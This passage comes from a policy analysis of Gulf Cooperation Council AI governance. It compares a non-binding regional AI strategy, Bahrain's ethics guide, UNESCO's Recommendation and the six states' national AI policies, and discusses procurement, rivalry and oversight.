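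The strategy could change some things in practice, though probably not that week. Kuwait's Central Agency for Information Technology hosted the meeting that commissioned the strategy, so its staff probably know the text. If the ministry asks them for advice, they could suggest contract conditions that match it, such as requiring the chatbot to hand difficult questions to a person, or requiring the supplier to test it in Gulf dialects as well as formal Arabic. The ministry might accept because this is less work than writing its own. A supplier that also hopes to sell to Bahrain and Saudi Arabia might offer these conditions without being asked.

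The ministry's budget, its choice of supplier, its need for a chatbot and any contract it had already signed would stay the same.

If Kuwait's cabinet instructed ministries to apply the strategy, their procurement staff would then have a duty to do so. They would owe that duty to their own government, which could instead adopt some of the strategy's recommendations and drop the rest.

### Whether a non-binding text is empty

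The chatbot example may seem to confirm what a sceptic would say about guiding strategies in general. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government changes its behaviour to fit a common text only if ignoring the text would cost it something.
2. Ignoring a guiding strategy costs nothing.
3. When a government does act in line with such a strategy, it was going to do so anyway.
4. A guiding strategy therefore changes nothing.

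The history of VAT gives the sceptic some support, since states acted when delay had become expensive. But sometimes a government needs no pressure because it already wants to act, and it lacks the staff or experience to work out how. A ministry that has never bought an AI system would naturally look for contract terms in a text that five neighbouring governments have also accepted, much as legislatures use model laws. This works only if the text is specific enough to copy, so a strategy of broad aims would not help the ministry much.

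Ignoring guidance could also cost a state money. The Gulf states have been trying to buy software together. In November 2023, according to iGA, the agency heads discussed minimum requirements for opening negotiations with companies, a process that had already begun with Microsoft. A state that stays out of such an arrangement has to negotiate alone, and as a smaller customer it may well pay more. If the six governments put shared conditions for AI into their joint purchases, suppliers would have good reason to meet them everywhere, even if no government passed a law. This could take time, since the agency heads were still recommending further talks with software suppliers eighteen months after the 2023 discussion.

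Comparison with its neighbours can also embarrass a state that does nothing. The ministers pay attention to rankings. At their October 2024 meeting, they praised the member states' positions in the UN survey and decided to circulate the General Secretariat's report to all six, according to MCIT's *Qatar hosts the 8th meeting of the Ministerial Committee for e-Government* (2024). The GCC's award for digital government works in a similar way. But the UN survey measures online services, telecommunications and skills in general, so a state could rise in it without acting on the AI strategy.

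The sceptic's third claim, that governments only do what they already intended, is the hardest to answer. Most of the visible activity around the GCC's digital strategies comes from Bahrain, which wrote much of them and would probably have pursued the same policies alone. A state that adopted the common text with no plans of its own, or changed an existing rule to match its neighbours', would be a convincing counterexample, but the official notices on the e-government strategy record neither case.

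Guidance is therefore most likely to work where a government gains from doing the same as the others, as in joint purchasing or data exchange. It is much less likely to work where following it is expensive or awkward, as when a government would have to publish an AI system's errors or give up a system that a minister likes. Joint purchasing and borrowed contract terms would not help much there, and comparing states' progress would help only if the results were public. The committee has had Bahrain's model for measuring progress since 2021. If it published each state's scores, the government that came last would at least have to answer questions.

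## The common guide to AI ethics

The Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use, Bahrain's guide to AI ethics, is a set of values and principles. It is about three years older than the strategy, so governments have had some time to adopt it.

### Adoption in Muscat

GCC committees dealt with the guide at four meetings, but the meeting notices are worded so similarly that it is hard to tell which meeting adopted it.

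| Date | Body | Reported action |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of 1 November 2023 | Executive Committee, 25th meeting, online | Approved the guide and sent it to the ministers |
| 9 November 2023 | Ministerial Committee, 7th meeting, Muscat | Approved the guide |
| Notice of 5 June 2024 | Executive Committee, 26th meeting, Doha | Discussed "approval" of the guide |
| May 2025 | Executive Committee, 27th meeting, Kuwait | Endorsed the guide and approved the strategy project |

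The ministers most likely adopted the guide in Muscat on 9 November 2023. iGA reported their approval the same day, and the chair of the October 2026 meeting also gave the year as 2023. The Oman Observer's *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics* reports only that the ministers "reviewed" the guide. The two reports are compatible, since a committee normally reviews a text before approving it, but all the clear evidence of approval comes from Bahrain, which wrote the guide.

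iGA lists the guide's approval among the subjects that the agency heads discussed at the Doha meeting, even though the ministers who rank above them had approved it seven months earlier. The agency heads were probably following up on the ministers' decision, as they regularly do. They could also have been looking at a revised text, although no notice mentions a revision. According to The Daily Tribune, they endorsed the guide in Kuwait a year later, but this was renewed support that the guide did not need to take effect.

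Bahrain itself adopted the guide in July 2025. iGA's *UNESCO Launches Global Report on Bahrain's AI Readiness* dates "adoption" to 2023 in a list of Bahraini initiatives, but that is the year of the GCC decision.

The agency heads wanted the guide to reach people outside their own committees. In November 2023, iGA reported that the General Secretariat would introduce it to senior committees across the GCC.

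### The four core principles

When Bahrain adopted the guide, iGA published a summary of it. According to the summary, AI should respect human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of the GCC states, and it should promote regional cooperation, environmental protection and human well-being. The summary also includes four core principles, which are too general to show what each would require in practice.

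One of the guide's principles is to preserve human autonomy. A developer could do this by building a system that a person can overrule, and a public body could do it by leaving the real decision with an official who is willing to disagree with the system. In AI ethics, autonomy also means that a system should not manipulate the people it deals with. A chatbot that pressed an elderly resident into dropping a complaint would violate autonomy in this sense, even if an official could overrule everything it did.

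The developer is mainly responsible for safety and reliability, and has to test the system before delivering it. The public body then has to check that the system still works after the law changes or different people start to apply. Users can report faults if someone is responsible for receiving the reports.

Justice and non-discrimination require a developer to look for bias in the data the system learns from. The public body has to compare the results for different groups, because only it can see all the decisions. A resident who uses the service sees one decision and usually cannot tell whether other people are treated better.

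The fourth principle is to protect privacy and data security. Developers should collect no more data than the system needs, and public bodies should control who can see it. For an official, this might mean not pasting a resident's file into a public chatbot.

iGA's summary contains no such list of duties. It also does not mention a responsible person, an inspection or a way to complain. A press notice has little room for detail, so the manual itself may be more exact. However, the longer description in the Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025) is just as general, and the main thing it adds is the prevention of harm.

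### UNESCO's Recommendation and the assessment of Bahrain

The Gulf states had accepted a text on AI ethics before the guide. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, according to UNESCO's Arabic edition. UNESCO records that all 193 of its member states at the time adopted it. They included the six members of the GCC. The Recommendation is voluntary, like the guide.

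The two texts share many principles, including human dignity, privacy, fairness and care for the environment. They differ more in their foundations. The Recommendation starts from human rights, whereas the guide, as iGA summarises it, combines human dignity with Islamic principles and Gulf identity. Both foundations can still support the same rules for a particular system. For example, a ministry could cite either one for refusing to sell residents' medical records.

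A bigger difference is that UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* names transparency and accountability as principles, and iGA's summary of the guide does not. Under the Recommendation, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to ask a designated member of staff to review it. It should also always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or a legal entity. The Recommendation also covers areas of policy, including data governance, gender, education and health.

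UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment meant to find gaps in their laws, institutions and data. The report on Bahrain, dated 12 November 2025, covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In her foreword, Lidia Brito, a senior UNESCO official, credits Bahrain with a rapid rise in the UN's e-government index, work on a national AI strategy and participation in the GCC guide.

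Brito identifies three remaining challenges: coordination between government bodies, slow progress on a national framework for sharing data, and investment in advanced research and skills. She reports that the assessment recommends building AI ethics more deeply into national practice and improving the means of transparency, accountability and public engagement. Bahrain had adopted the GCC guide less than four months earlier.

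Most of the report's criticism is in the foreword. The rest is mainly a favourable account of Bahrain's programmes, and the acknowledgements thank UNESCO on the country's behalf, so the report should not be read as an outside inspection. For example, the legal chapter presents the GCC guide as part of "a comprehensive system that upholds due process". Due process means fair procedure, such as a hearing or an appeal, but the only contributions listed for the guide in that passage are sustainability, harm prevention, non-discrimination and respect for dignity, none of which is a procedure.

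The chapter says more about national law. It states that Bahrain's data protection law of 2018 requires safeguards for automated decisions, and that people can appeal such decisions and have a human review them. It also states that the public can see regular reports on how AI systems perform, but names none. If these reports exist and cover individual systems, they would be a more useful check than anything in iGA's summary of the guide.

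The report's executive summary ends with seven recommendations, including a shared data infrastructure, a national strategy with measurable goals and campaigns to improve public understanding of AI. None concerns complaints or appeals, although Brito's foreword lists accountability among the improvements the assessment recommends.

The GCC's agency heads also reviewed the outcome of a workshop on UNESCO's text in May 2026. The six governments therefore have two sets of AI principles to follow up, and UNESCO's has more detail on what a person can do about a bad decision.

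### The ethics document for prosecutors

The guide is easily confused with a second GCC text on AI ethics, which is for public prosecutors. Bahrain drafted both. The GCC's attorneys general and public prosecutors adopted the prosecutors' text in Muscat on 16 October 2023, less than four weeks before the digital government ministers approved the guide there.

The GCC's published text has eight principles and nine articles, but news reports give different numbers. Qatar News Agency's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023) counts ten principles because it separates justice from fairness and adds confidentiality, which the published text places under safety. The Daily Tribune's *GCC endorses Bahrain's ethical framework for AI* counts nineteen articles, which may be a mistake for nine.

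The introduction describes the document as non-mandatory guidance. Its articles are nevertheless quite specific:

- Under Article 2, a prosecutor has to make the decision in a case, and nobody should have to accept a decision made by AI. Developers and prosecution offices should test the data for bias, and staff should quickly shut down a system that turns out to be biased.
- Under Article 3, staff may not blame the software for a wrong decision. The office has to identify who is responsible for each stage and provide a way to challenge automated decisions.
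- Under Article 4, the office has to tell the parties when AI helped to produce a decision about them, such as a settlement or a penalty issued without a full trial. They can ask for an explanation.
- Under Article 5, the office should explain the data and algorithms in plain language as far as possible, and the developer has to keep records of how the system works.

The remaining articles cover security, human values, energy use and privacy. Article 9 rules out surveillance that violates Gulf or international standards. It also leaves developers and prosecution offices to balance privacy and individual rights against innovation, without indicating which should take priority.

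Prosecutors can take away a person's liberty, so they have good reason to accept stricter rules than other officials. They can also write such rules more easily, because criminal procedure already has familiar parties, decisions and appeals. A general guide must also cover hospital scanners and traffic cameras, and it is difficult to write one appeal procedure for both.

The document does not set a deadline for an explanation or name the body that would hear a challenge. Article 2, which reserves decisions for prosecutors, is also in some tension with Article 3, which provides for challenges to automated decisions. The most likely reading is that software may prepare a decision but a prosecutor must take responsibility for it.

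The guide has had some effect in Bahrain, where Attorney General Ali Al-Buainain issued Resolution 13 of 2024 to bring it into prosecutors' work. The resolution could turn the guidance into an instruction only for Bahrain's own staff, because a Bahraini official has no authority over prosecutors in Riyadh or Doha. The Daily Tribune nevertheless describes it as an order to prosecution services across the GCC.

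| Provision | GCC AI ethics guide, as iGA summarises it | Prosecution document | UNESCO's Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI was used | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Giving an explanation | Not mentioned | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Identifying who is responsible | Not mentioned | Yes, for each stage | Yes |
| A way to challenge a decision | Not mentioned | Yes, but no named body | Yes, through designated staff |

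### Software that flags welfare claims

Suppose a ministry in Bahrain receives 10,000 claims for income support in a month. It buys software that reads each claim and flags some for refusal, and an official makes the final decision. Of the claimants, 500 are not entitled to the money. The software flags 450 of them (90%), but it also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 who are entitled (10%).

Under the principle of human autonomy, the ministry should not let the software refuse claims by itself, at least if autonomy means human control. But one official who works 140 hours a month has only six minutes for each of the 1,400 flags, and could end up agreeing with nearly all of them. The principle sets no minimum time for a review, so the ministry could claim to follow it while the software made the decisions in practice.

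The supplier could truthfully advertise the software as 90% accurate, because it sorts 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly. Yet 950 of the 1,400 people it flags, or about two-thirds, are entitled to the money. Entitled claimants so outnumber the others that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. The reliability principle would clearly rule out software that crashes or loses files, but it sets no acceptable rate of error, so it does not settle whether a system is reliable enough when most of its flags are wrong. The answer should depend on what happens to the people flagged. The ministry might tolerate these figures if a flag leads only to a phone call, but they are terrible if it stops a family's payments.

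Justice and non-discrimination would rule out marking a claim down because the applicant is a woman. Indirect discrimination is harder to deal with. The software might use the applicant's home district, which could stand in for religion or family background, or it might flag irregular income as suspicious, which would count against casual workers. The ministry would have to compare wrongful refusals between groups to detect this.

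This brings fairness into conflict with privacy. The ministry cannot check whether the software treats religious groups equally unless it knows or can estimate claimants' religion, but privacy is a good reason not to collect that information. One solution is for a separate body to test a sample of claims and give the ministry only the totals. iGA's summary does not rank the two principles or suggest a compromise, so the ministry would have to choose.

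The broader values are less helpful. Human dignity is a reason to write polite letters and to avoid treating every claimant as a suspect. Well-being might be a reason to pay people while officials check their claims, but it could equally be a reason to save public money for families who need it more.

A claimant whom the ministry wrongly refuses would want to know whether software was involved, why it flagged the claim, who can correct the mistake and whether the ministry will pay the money it withheld. The four principles cover none of these questions. The prosecution document would cover the first three, but it does not apply to a welfare ministry. UNESCO's Recommendation covers them too, though a claimant could not enforce it. The claimant's best chance is Bahrain's own law, with the safeguards and appeals that the Kingdom of Bahrain's report describes. The report also mentions a draft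 AI law that would give people a right to compensation when AI systems cause damage, but parliament was still reviewing the draft in November 2025.

The guide would be most useful before the ministry signs the contract. The report describes Bahraini purchasing guidelines that already require a risk assessment, prior approval and later reviews. An official could use the four principles as headings for the risk assessment and ask the supplier for separate error rates for entitled and unentitled claimants. The ministry would then know about the 950 wrongful flags before anyone lost a payment.

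### The guide, the strategy and the states

An ethics guide covers how to build and use any AI system, while a strategy sets out what a government plans to do with AI. In the welfare example, a strategy might encourage ministries to train their staff and use software to handle claims by a set date. The guide would apply even if the government had no such plan or its plan had ended.

The guide and the strategy can support each other. Most of the problems in the example come from a lack of procedures and staff, and a strategy can provide both. It could fund a shared team to test systems for bias or commit each state to naming an official who handles complaints. It could also make these problems worse if it rewarded ministries for the number of AI systems they introduced, since careful testing takes time. No public evidence shows which approach the GCC AI strategy takes.

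Bahrain is the only state known to have formally adopted the guide. Its national AI policy, published on the same day, lists the texts to comply with as the guide and the country's data protection and state documents laws, according to iGA. This gives Bahraini ministries a stronger reason to follow the guide than the GCC's approval did, although being listed with laws does not make the guide a law.

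Two of the other states have their own ethics texts. Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles provide for audits and compliance monitoring, according to Al-Khalifa (2024) in *FALQs*, a Library of Congress legal guide. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists ethical use, privacy and data security among its aims. Both texts overlap with the GCC guide, so neither government would gain much by adopting it, and Saudi Arabia would be replacing monitored principles with more general ones.

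Kuwait, Oman and Qatar have not announced adopting the guide. Their ministries could still be using it informally, for instance by copying its principles into a contract, which would be hard to detect from outside.

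## The six national AI policies

Like the ethics guide, a common strategy has to compete with plans that governments already have. Each of the six states had some form of national AI plan before the ministers met in October 2026. These plans differ a good deal in how detailed they are, who runs them and how much funding they have.

### The comparative study of 2025

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares one plan from each state, published between 2018 and 2024. It also uses data protection and cybersecurity laws, official statements, academic work and press reports. It excludes ten other documents as irrelevant and covers nothing later than January 2025.

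The researchers coded the documents by marking passages with themes from a list they had prepared. To check consistency, they compared two coders' work using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.78, which corresponds to agreement on 89% of the decisions if chance alone would have produced agreement on half of them.

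They interpreted the results using two theories. In the multiple streams framework, policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and political support come together. Multi-stakeholder governance is about how far companies, universities and civil society take part in policymaking alongside the government.

Albous and colleagues' main finding is that all six governments rely on soft regulation, steering AI through strategies and ethical principles instead of enforceable law. None had a comprehensive AI law. Guidance was also growing faster than legislation, with four AI governance documents in 2024 but only one new AI provision in the states' laws. The researchers accept that light rules help governments and companies adopt AI quickly, but warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government advertises principles that nobody enforces.

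The plans overlap most on privacy, according to the study's count of ethical principles.

| Principle | Plans that mention it | States whose plans leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 6 | None |
| Accountability | 5 | Oman |
| Transparency | 5 | Qatar |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 4 | Kuwait, Qatar |
| Human oversight | 3 | Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
| Robustness and safety | 3 | Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |

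A country may address a topic in another document even if its national AI plan omits it. Saudi Arabia's plan, for example, leaves out human oversight, but the country has a separate text on AI ethics. Plans that do mention a topic may give it a whole chapter or a single sentence.

The study also gives each principle a score of ln(6/n), where n is the number of plans that mention it. Privacy, which is in all six plans, scores 0, while a principle in only one plan scores 1.79. The score measures how rare a principle is, but a reader could easily take the 0 to mean that privacy is unimportant. The simple counts are safer to use, partly because some of the published averages look wrong. The study gives human oversight an average of 0.58, but the formula produces about 0.35 across all six plans, or 0.69 across the three that mention it.

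Albous and colleagues found the strongest political support for AI in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had specialised agencies and large budgets. Qatar had successful digital services but no full legal framework for AI. Oman and Kuwait had strategies without clear steps for carrying them out. The researchers credit all six states with comprehensive strategies but elsewhere say that Bahrain lacks one. The second claim is better supported, since most of their references for Bahrain are government web pages.

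The researchers acknowledge that documents can miss what officials do in practice, and that they studied the plans' aims rather than their long-term effects. They also treat a strong data protection law as a sign that a government welcomes outsiders into policymaking. This sign is doubtful, because a government may pass such a law mainly to reassure foreign companies.

The number of documents a government publishes is also a poor guide. *Positioning the GCC in the AI Race*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Rudigier, Sen and Huangfu, 2025), found 65 Saudi policies and 8 Emirati ones in an OECD catalogue. Qatar was missing from the catalogue, although it had published a national AI strategy in 2019. The students took its absence as a sign that AI was not its main focus, but the catalogue may have been incomplete.

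### National policies at the end of 2026

The UAE has changed its policy most since the study, but there is news from every state.

| State | Main body for AI | Strategy or policy | Data protection rules | Main project of 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | National strategy (2020), risk framework (2026) | Law (2023) | More computing capacity, mass training |
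| UAE | Federal Authority for AI and Data | National strategy (2018), strategy for AI agents (2026) | Federal law (2021) | AI agents in half of federal government |
| Qatar | MCIT, with other bodies | National strategy (2019) | Law (2016) | Qai, a state-owned AI infrastructure company |
| Oman | Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology | National programme for AI | Law (2022) | Pilot projects in public services |
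| Kuwait | Two agencies, for regulation and for government systems | National strategy (2024) | Regulation for telecoms and IT providers (2024) | Cloud computing and linked government systems |
| Bahrain | iGA | National policy on using AI (2025) | Law (2018) | AI in public services, training for officials |

None of the new policies in the table is a general AI law. Bahrain's parliament was considering one in late 2025.

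#### The United Arab Emirates

On 14 June 2026, the UAE created the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the Cabinet. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, heads it. According to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, the authority took over the work of the AI office, the data office and the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator. It develops legislation and strategy, manages government data platforms and oversees digital services.

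This probably affects the GCC's committees too. The telecommunications regulator announced the results of the committees' May 2025 meeting on the UAE's behalf, and the section that did this work now belongs to the new authority. If the authority has inherited the UAE's seat, its delegates can put a common GCC text into Emirati policy more easily than the regulator's delegates could.

The main Emirati project is to use AI agents in government. An agent can carry out a task in several steps, such as checking an application, requesting a missing document and issuing a permit. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced in April 2026 that the government would use agents for half of its work within two years. By August, more than 100 federal officials had attended a workshop on using agents in policy and strategy, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform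 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

In late November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared platform called FedAI, which gives government bodies access to AI models and tools. The main targets, as listed by Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, are to:

- train 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%
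- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%
- run at least 90% of the AI agents on secure government infrastructure

It is unclear what the government will count towards the half. Gokulan writes of "sectors, services and processes", while Al Olama spoke only of federal services in an October report by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. If the target counts services, and one of a ministry's ten services handles 91% of applications while the other nine handle 1% each, the ministry could meet the target by converting five small services that together handle only 5% of applications. The deadline is also vague. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but in October Al Olama still spoke of the next two years.

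The accuracy target has a similar problem. A ministry that already decides 95% of cases correctly cannot raise its accuracy by 90%, though it could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% of cases to 0.5%.

The Cabinet has also approved an assistant called Mira as the only platform for the UAE government's services, according to Sky News Arabia. Gulf News reports that Mira is due to start in March 2027.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs a UAE ministerial council on AI and development, stressed in November that the country's federal and local governments had to work together, Emarat Al Youm reported. Abu Dhabi has its own project with the American company OpenAI to speed up public services. A GCC strategy therefore has to fit the plans of individual emirates as well as those of the federal government.

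#### Saudi Arabia

SDAIA is responsible for both data and AI in Saudi Arabia. In July 2026, it launched a national framework for managing AI risks. *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (Arab News, 2026) describes it as a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring those risks. The framework is meant to guide government bodies and companies, so it is still soft regulation, but it is much closer to a working procedure than to a list of principles. A ministry could use it to prepare for buying an AI system.

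The government has also put a lot of effort into skills. By September 2026, it had trained more than a million people, according to *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI* (Joudah, 2026). That total does not show how many of them learned enough to build or check an AI system.

#### Qatar

According to Rudigier and fellow students, writing in 2025, Qatar had no central AI authority. MCIT oversaw the national strategy, and the students could not tell from policy documents what the country's AI committee did. A short Gulf Times notice, *PM chairs digital transformation meeting* (2026), reports that on 30 November 2026 the prime minister chaired a committee that reviewed progress on the Digital Government Strategy, but it does not mention AI.

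The largest new project is Qai. According to Ghanem's *‘No longer a future concept’*, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund founded it in December 2025 to build, run and invest in data centres and high-performance computing. A Qatari official told Ghanem of a multibillion-riyal programme of AI projects across the country.

#### Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain

Oman has piloted AI in health, education, justice, procurement and governance. According to Ghanem, Ali Al Shidani, the undersecretary for communications and information technology, called these pilots successful in February 2026 but gave no results. The pilots could still be useful to the other states, because a ministry planning a similar system would want to know what went wrong as well as what worked.

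In October 2025, Kuwait's Communications and Information Technology Regulatory Authority was still developing policies and a regulatory framework for AI, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait implements new strategies to drive innovation and digital transformation* (2025). The Central Agency for Information Technology, which published the national strategy, was working on the underlying systems: a move to cloud computing, a platform to connect government databases and common management of the links between programs. Arab Times gives two people, Khaled Al-Zamel and Najat Ibrahim, the title of acting director general of the agency. Al-Zamel also chairs the regulator, so the two bodies may be closer than they appear.

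Bahrain's national policy of July 2025 is mainly for officials who develop digital services, along with decision-makers and legislators. According to iGA, its four pillars are legal compliance, the use and adoption of AI, public education, and local and international cooperation. TradeArabia's *Bahrain outlines AI-driven digital government plans at Smart Cities Summit* (2026) reported that, a year later, an official still presented better services and higher international rankings as the main achievements of the country's digital programme.

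The Bahraini policy may be the best available clue to what the GCC strategy contains. In May 2025, two months before iGA launched the national policy, the agency heads asked it to draft the GCC strategy, and both texts seem to be mainly about the use of AI in government. iGA might well have reused the national policy's four pillars, although the other five states could have asked for something different.

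### Where the policies agree and differ

All six states have some data protection rules, but they differ in which organisations they cover. Albous and colleagues point out that Kuwait's regulation applies only to telecommunications and IT service providers and leaves out the government's own use of data. The UAE's federal law, as issued in 2021, also exempts public bodies that process personal data. These exemptions matter more for a strategy on government services than for one on business. The strictest rules are in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone that regulated the processing of personal data by AI systems in September 2023, but they do not apply to ministries.

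Saudi Arabia and the UAE have each put data and AI under one authority, while Qatar and Kuwait have spread the work over several bodies. A Saudi or Emirati delegate to a GCC meeting may therefore be able to speak for most of their country's relevant policy, but a Qatari delegate might need to consult the country's cybersecurity agency, which issued guidelines on the secure use of AI in 2024.

Human control could be harder to agree on. The Bahraini text that Albous and colleagues quote says that "humans should always be in control of AI systems and their use" and that AI should not replace human judgment. The UAE wants agents to carry out whole tasks, and Sheikh Mohammed calls AI an executive partner in government. A common text could cover both positions by calling for human control in general terms. A list of decisions that an agent must leave to a person, such as cancelling a residence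 permit, would be more useful, but the UAE would then have to accept limits on its largest AI project.

The differences in procurement are easier to reconcile. FedAI allows Emirati ministries to share systems instead of each paying for its own, while Bahrain's guidelines require a risk assessment before a purchase. These approaches work well together because a risk assessment is most valuable for a system that many ministries will use. The Saudi risk framework could supply the method for these assessments.

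All the states that have announced partners are open to foreign companies, especially American ones. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI among the companies that have joined FedAI. Nine technology companies are also helping to train federal staff, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata). Kuwait worked with Microsoft on a digital skills programme in 2025.

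Foreign companies can supply the UAE with models, but the UAE wants to run nearly all of its agents on secure infrastructure that its government controls. Smaller states may find this expensive to copy. They could rent capacity from a neighbour, but would then depend on that neighbour's government as well as on the foreign supplier.

The states' international commitments are almost identical. All six accepted UNESCO's Recommendation, and none had joined the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI by the time of the 2025 study. Albous and colleagues also find that the Gulf plans share most of their principles with the European Union's AI Act, but only the Act turns them into legal duties for high-risk systems. The six governments could therefore agree on another set of principles fairly quickly, but they have shown much less interest in binding rules.

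### Rivalry over investment, chips and computing

Competition between the Gulf states is a reason to expect little from a common strategy. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to be a leading centre for AI, so each wants investors, chips and data centres for itself. If these resources determine which countries succeed, and neither government will let a GCC committee divide them, the strategy can deal only with minor matters.

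The ambitions of the UAE and Saudi Arabia overlap. In the plans that Albous and colleagues quote, the UAE hopes to be one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia wants to be among the leading economies that use and export data and AI after 2030. Saudi Arabia had committed $20 billion to AI by 2030, while the UAE expected AI to add as much as $91 billion in growth. Qatar offered a $2.5 billion package of incentives. These figures don't show which country is ahead, because they mix spending, expected benefits and incentives. They are also at least two years old.

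Rankings do not settle the question either. Ghanem cites a 2025 study by TRG Datacentres, a Texan company, that ranked the United States first in the world for AI capability, the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third. It is hard to believe that both Gulf states are ahead of China, which has some of the world's best AI models. Rudigier and colleagues report that the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked the UAE 13th and Saudi Arabia 23rd for government readiness in 2024. Both rankings put the UAE first in the Gulf, but a proper comparison would need each country's spending and installed computing capacity, measured in the same way.

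In November 2025, the United States authorised exports of Nvidia's AI chips to two competing companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both companies needed Washington's permission more than anything else, and in principle their governments could have asked for it together. Each government may have expected better terms on its own.

The Gulf states could compete more sharply over computing. At the conference Ghanem covered, Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, said that Saudi Arabia offers computing at 11 cents per million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The price is meant to attract customers, some of whom could otherwise go to the UAE or Qatar. Andrew Hanna, head of the technology company ZainTech, told Ghanem that cheap energy gives the whole region an advantage. But if every Gulf state can offer cheap energy, they have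 to compete for investors on something else.

Rudigier and colleagues see less direct competition. They describe Saudi Arabia as building AI mainly for use at home, the UAE as better at attracting investment and international attention, and Qatar as more of an investor than a builder. This description was reasonable in mid-2025, although the Saudi plan to export AI never fitted it well. It is already out of date, because Qatar has since founded a company to build data centres.

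The rivalry is therefore real, although the available figures do not show how intense it is. The claim that everything outside industry is minor is weaker. Digital government ministers were always likely to produce a strategy about public services, which are a large subject themselves. The UAE alone plans to train 80,000 officials for its new system.

Industrial rivals can also share rules for these services. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both wanted to attract business, yet they were the only two states to introduce VAT on time under the GCC's agreement. A test of how well chatbots understand Gulf dialects and a common form for reporting agents' mistakes would be equally useful in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, whichever company built the system. The governments face common threats too, such as the Iranian attacks on data centres that Akhbar Al Khaleej mentioned in its headline on the October meeting.

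This reply works less well for procurement. A government that has invested in its own AI company may want its ministries to buy from that company. Common rules that treated all Gulf suppliers equally could help Humain sell in Abu Dhabi and G42 sell in Riyadh, which neither government would necessarily welcome. Rivalry is an even greater obstacle to the regional AI hub, with joint research and shared infrastructure, that Albous and colleagues recommend, because the six states would have to agree on where to put it.

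The timing also limits what the strategy can do in the richest states. The UAE set its target for AI agents six months before the GCC ministers met, and Saudi Arabia launched its risk framework three months before. The GCC strategy could influence details of these programmes but not the decision to start them. Kuwait and Oman have more to gain because they are still writing rules or testing systems and can borrow from a common text. But they could also copy the Saudi framework directly, so the GCC strategy has to offer them something better.

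### Surveillance, rights and independent oversight

Critics worry that Gulf governments are giving AI a large role in public life while few people outside government can check it. Albous and colleagues found that civil society had little influence on AI policy in any of the six states. Companies and universities had more, particularly in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Policymaking therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to object to an AI system, such as residents it has treated unfairly.

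The UAE's national strategy describes using facial recognition to detect tired drivers, which could prevent accidents. Albous and colleagues warn that the technology may conflict with traditional values of modesty and personal space. The risk to rights is broader, because a camera that recognises drivers can also record where they go, and the police could use those records to identify people who attend a protest. A ban on facial recognition would also give up the safety benefit, but a narrower rule could require the system to delete the images once it has checked whether the driver is awake.

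Tools against misinformation raise a similar problem. Omar Al Omar, Kuwait's minister of state for communications, told the conference in February 2026 that misinformation threatens social cohesion. Software that finds false posts, such as fake health warnings, also identifies who wrote them, and a government could use it against people whose criticism is accurate but unwelcome.

AI agents could make surveillance easier even if nobody intends it. An agent that renews a permit may need a resident's employment, health and family records, which different ministries hold. If residents have to use one platform for every service, its records could show most of their dealings with the state. The UAE's plan to keep agents on secure government infrastructure protects this information from hackers and foreign companies, but not from misuse by the government.

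Oversight is weak partly because the same bodies promote AI and supervise it. The UAE's new authority includes the data office, which the country had set up to oversee its data protection law. An official there who found that an AI agent had misused personal data would now work for the minister in charge of spreading AI through the government. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA both promotes AI and supervises the data protection law. Combining these roles has some advantages, since people who build systems understand their faults. But unlike an outside regulator, they also have a reason to keep a project on schedule.

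Governments answer that people remain in charge. Huda Al Hashimi, an Emirati official, summed up the UAE's approach as "Human leads, AI enables", ANI reported. Al Olama said in October that the government puts people's safety and quality of life first. Kuwait's regulator promised to protect cybersecurity, the public interest and human values. Oman's Al Shidani stressed strong governance and ethical principles.

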